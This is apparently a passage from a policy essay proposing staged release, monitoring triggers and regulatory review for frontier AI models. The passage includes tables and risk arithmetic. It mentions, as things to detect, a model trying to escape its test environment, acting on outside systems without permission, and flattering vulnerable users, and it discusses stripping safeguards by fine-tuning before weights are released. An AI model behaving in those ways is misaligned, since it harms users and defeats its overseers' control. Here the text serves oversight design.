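| Flattery or encouragement of delusions | Long simulated conversations with vulnerable users | Whether the developer must retrain the model |

An outside team repeats the most important tests because the developer has a stake in the results. The agency that writes the tests does not decide whether the model has met the standard. This separation addresses the Federation of American Scientists' main objection to the American framework.

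The developer then widens access in stages.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Shortest duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed tests | A small test team, with no outside connections | 2 weeks | No attempt to escape the test environment |
| 2. Internal use | Staff, with limited permissions and complete records, plus government testers | 4 weeks | Testers have finished, and the developer has fixed serious flaws |
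| 3. Partners | About 50 organisations that defend important systems | 4 weeks | Partners have had time to patch the worst flaws the model finds |
| 4. Limited release | 1% of users, chosen at random | 2 weeks | No trigger reached, and a successful practice withdrawal |
| 5. General release | Everyone, with some abilities reserved for verified users | No limit | Regular reviews |

The first decision comes before staff begin to use the model, rather than at release. At each later step, the regulator receives the results and has five working days to object. Its approval is not required, so a slow regulator cannot delay a model by failing to reply.

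At 1 million uses a day, the model is used 14 million times in a two-week limited release. If it fails seriously once in a million uses, it will probably fail about 14 times. Even if monitoring detects only half of the failures, the chance of missing them all is about 0.1%. This check is valuable because the same fault would cause 100 failures a day after general release. But if the model fails once in 100 million uses, there is a 93% chance that monitoring will detect nothing, and general release would then cause about one failure a day. If a single failure of that kind could kill many people, a limited release with no detected failures provides almost no reassurance, and the regulator has to rely on the tests and safeguards from the earlier stages.

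The developer and regulator also agree on triggers in advance, so that they don't have to argue about what counts as serious while the harm continues.

| Signal | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts on an outside system without permission | One confirmed case | Stop similar tests or tasks at once, and report within 24 hours |
| Model gives real help with a serious attack | One confirmed case | Restrict that ability within 24 hours |
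| Evidence that someone has stolen the weights | Any credible sign | Tell the regulator immediately, and warn likely targets |
| Success rate of weekly simulated attacks on the safeguards | Twice the rate at release, confirmed by a second test | Repair within 7 days or restore the previous model |
| Complaints of harm to vulnerable users | Twice the rate in the group still using the old model | Investigate within 7 days, and stop widening access |
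| Gaps in monitoring | Records missing for more than 1% of uses | Stop widening access until the developer has fixed the gap |

A regulator should pause the model on weaker evidence in the early stages than in the later ones. In the earlier example, the threshold was about 17%, because a needless pause led to 1,000 illnesses a month and a real fault caused 5,000. With 1% of the users, a needless pause would lead to only 10 illnesses a month. If one malicious user could still cause all 5,000, a pause would be right whenever the fault was more than 0.2% likely. If the harm shrank in proportion to the number of users, the threshold would stay at 17%.

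The full sequence takes at least 12 weeks, which is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. Only models that reach the threshold for dangerous abilities should go through all of it. Others could go from the sealed tests straight to the limited release and reach everyone after about four weeks. The developer can make minor updates under a change control plan, but must return to stage 2 if an update lets the model take a new kind of action, such as sending payments, or raises its score on a dangerous ability by a set amount. The regulator measures that rise from the version it first examined, so that developers cannot avoid review through a series of small updates.

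The developer and regulator hold their first scheduled review 30 days after general release, when they compare the failures in use with those the tests predicted. They hold another at 90 days and then one every six months. At each six-monthly review, an outside team like METR's examines the developer's internal use and gives the regulator an unedited report. Permission to offer the model lapses after a year unless the developer has finished the studies it promised. The regulator also reviews its own thresholds every six months and publishes how often its tests missed a fault or raised a false alarm. If the tests for one kind of harm keep predicting failures that never happen, the regulator should shorten or drop them.

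Publishing the weights would need a separate decision, because none of these triggers could recall downloaded copies. Testers should first remove the model's safeguards by further training, as some users certainly would, and repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. They should then compare the results with those of models already available to download. If the new model adds little danger, a ban would protect nobody and would deny users the benefits of downloading it. If it adds a great deal, the developer should continue to host it until defenders have caught up. The regulator would have to set a date to review the decision, since a rival's release could change the answer within months.
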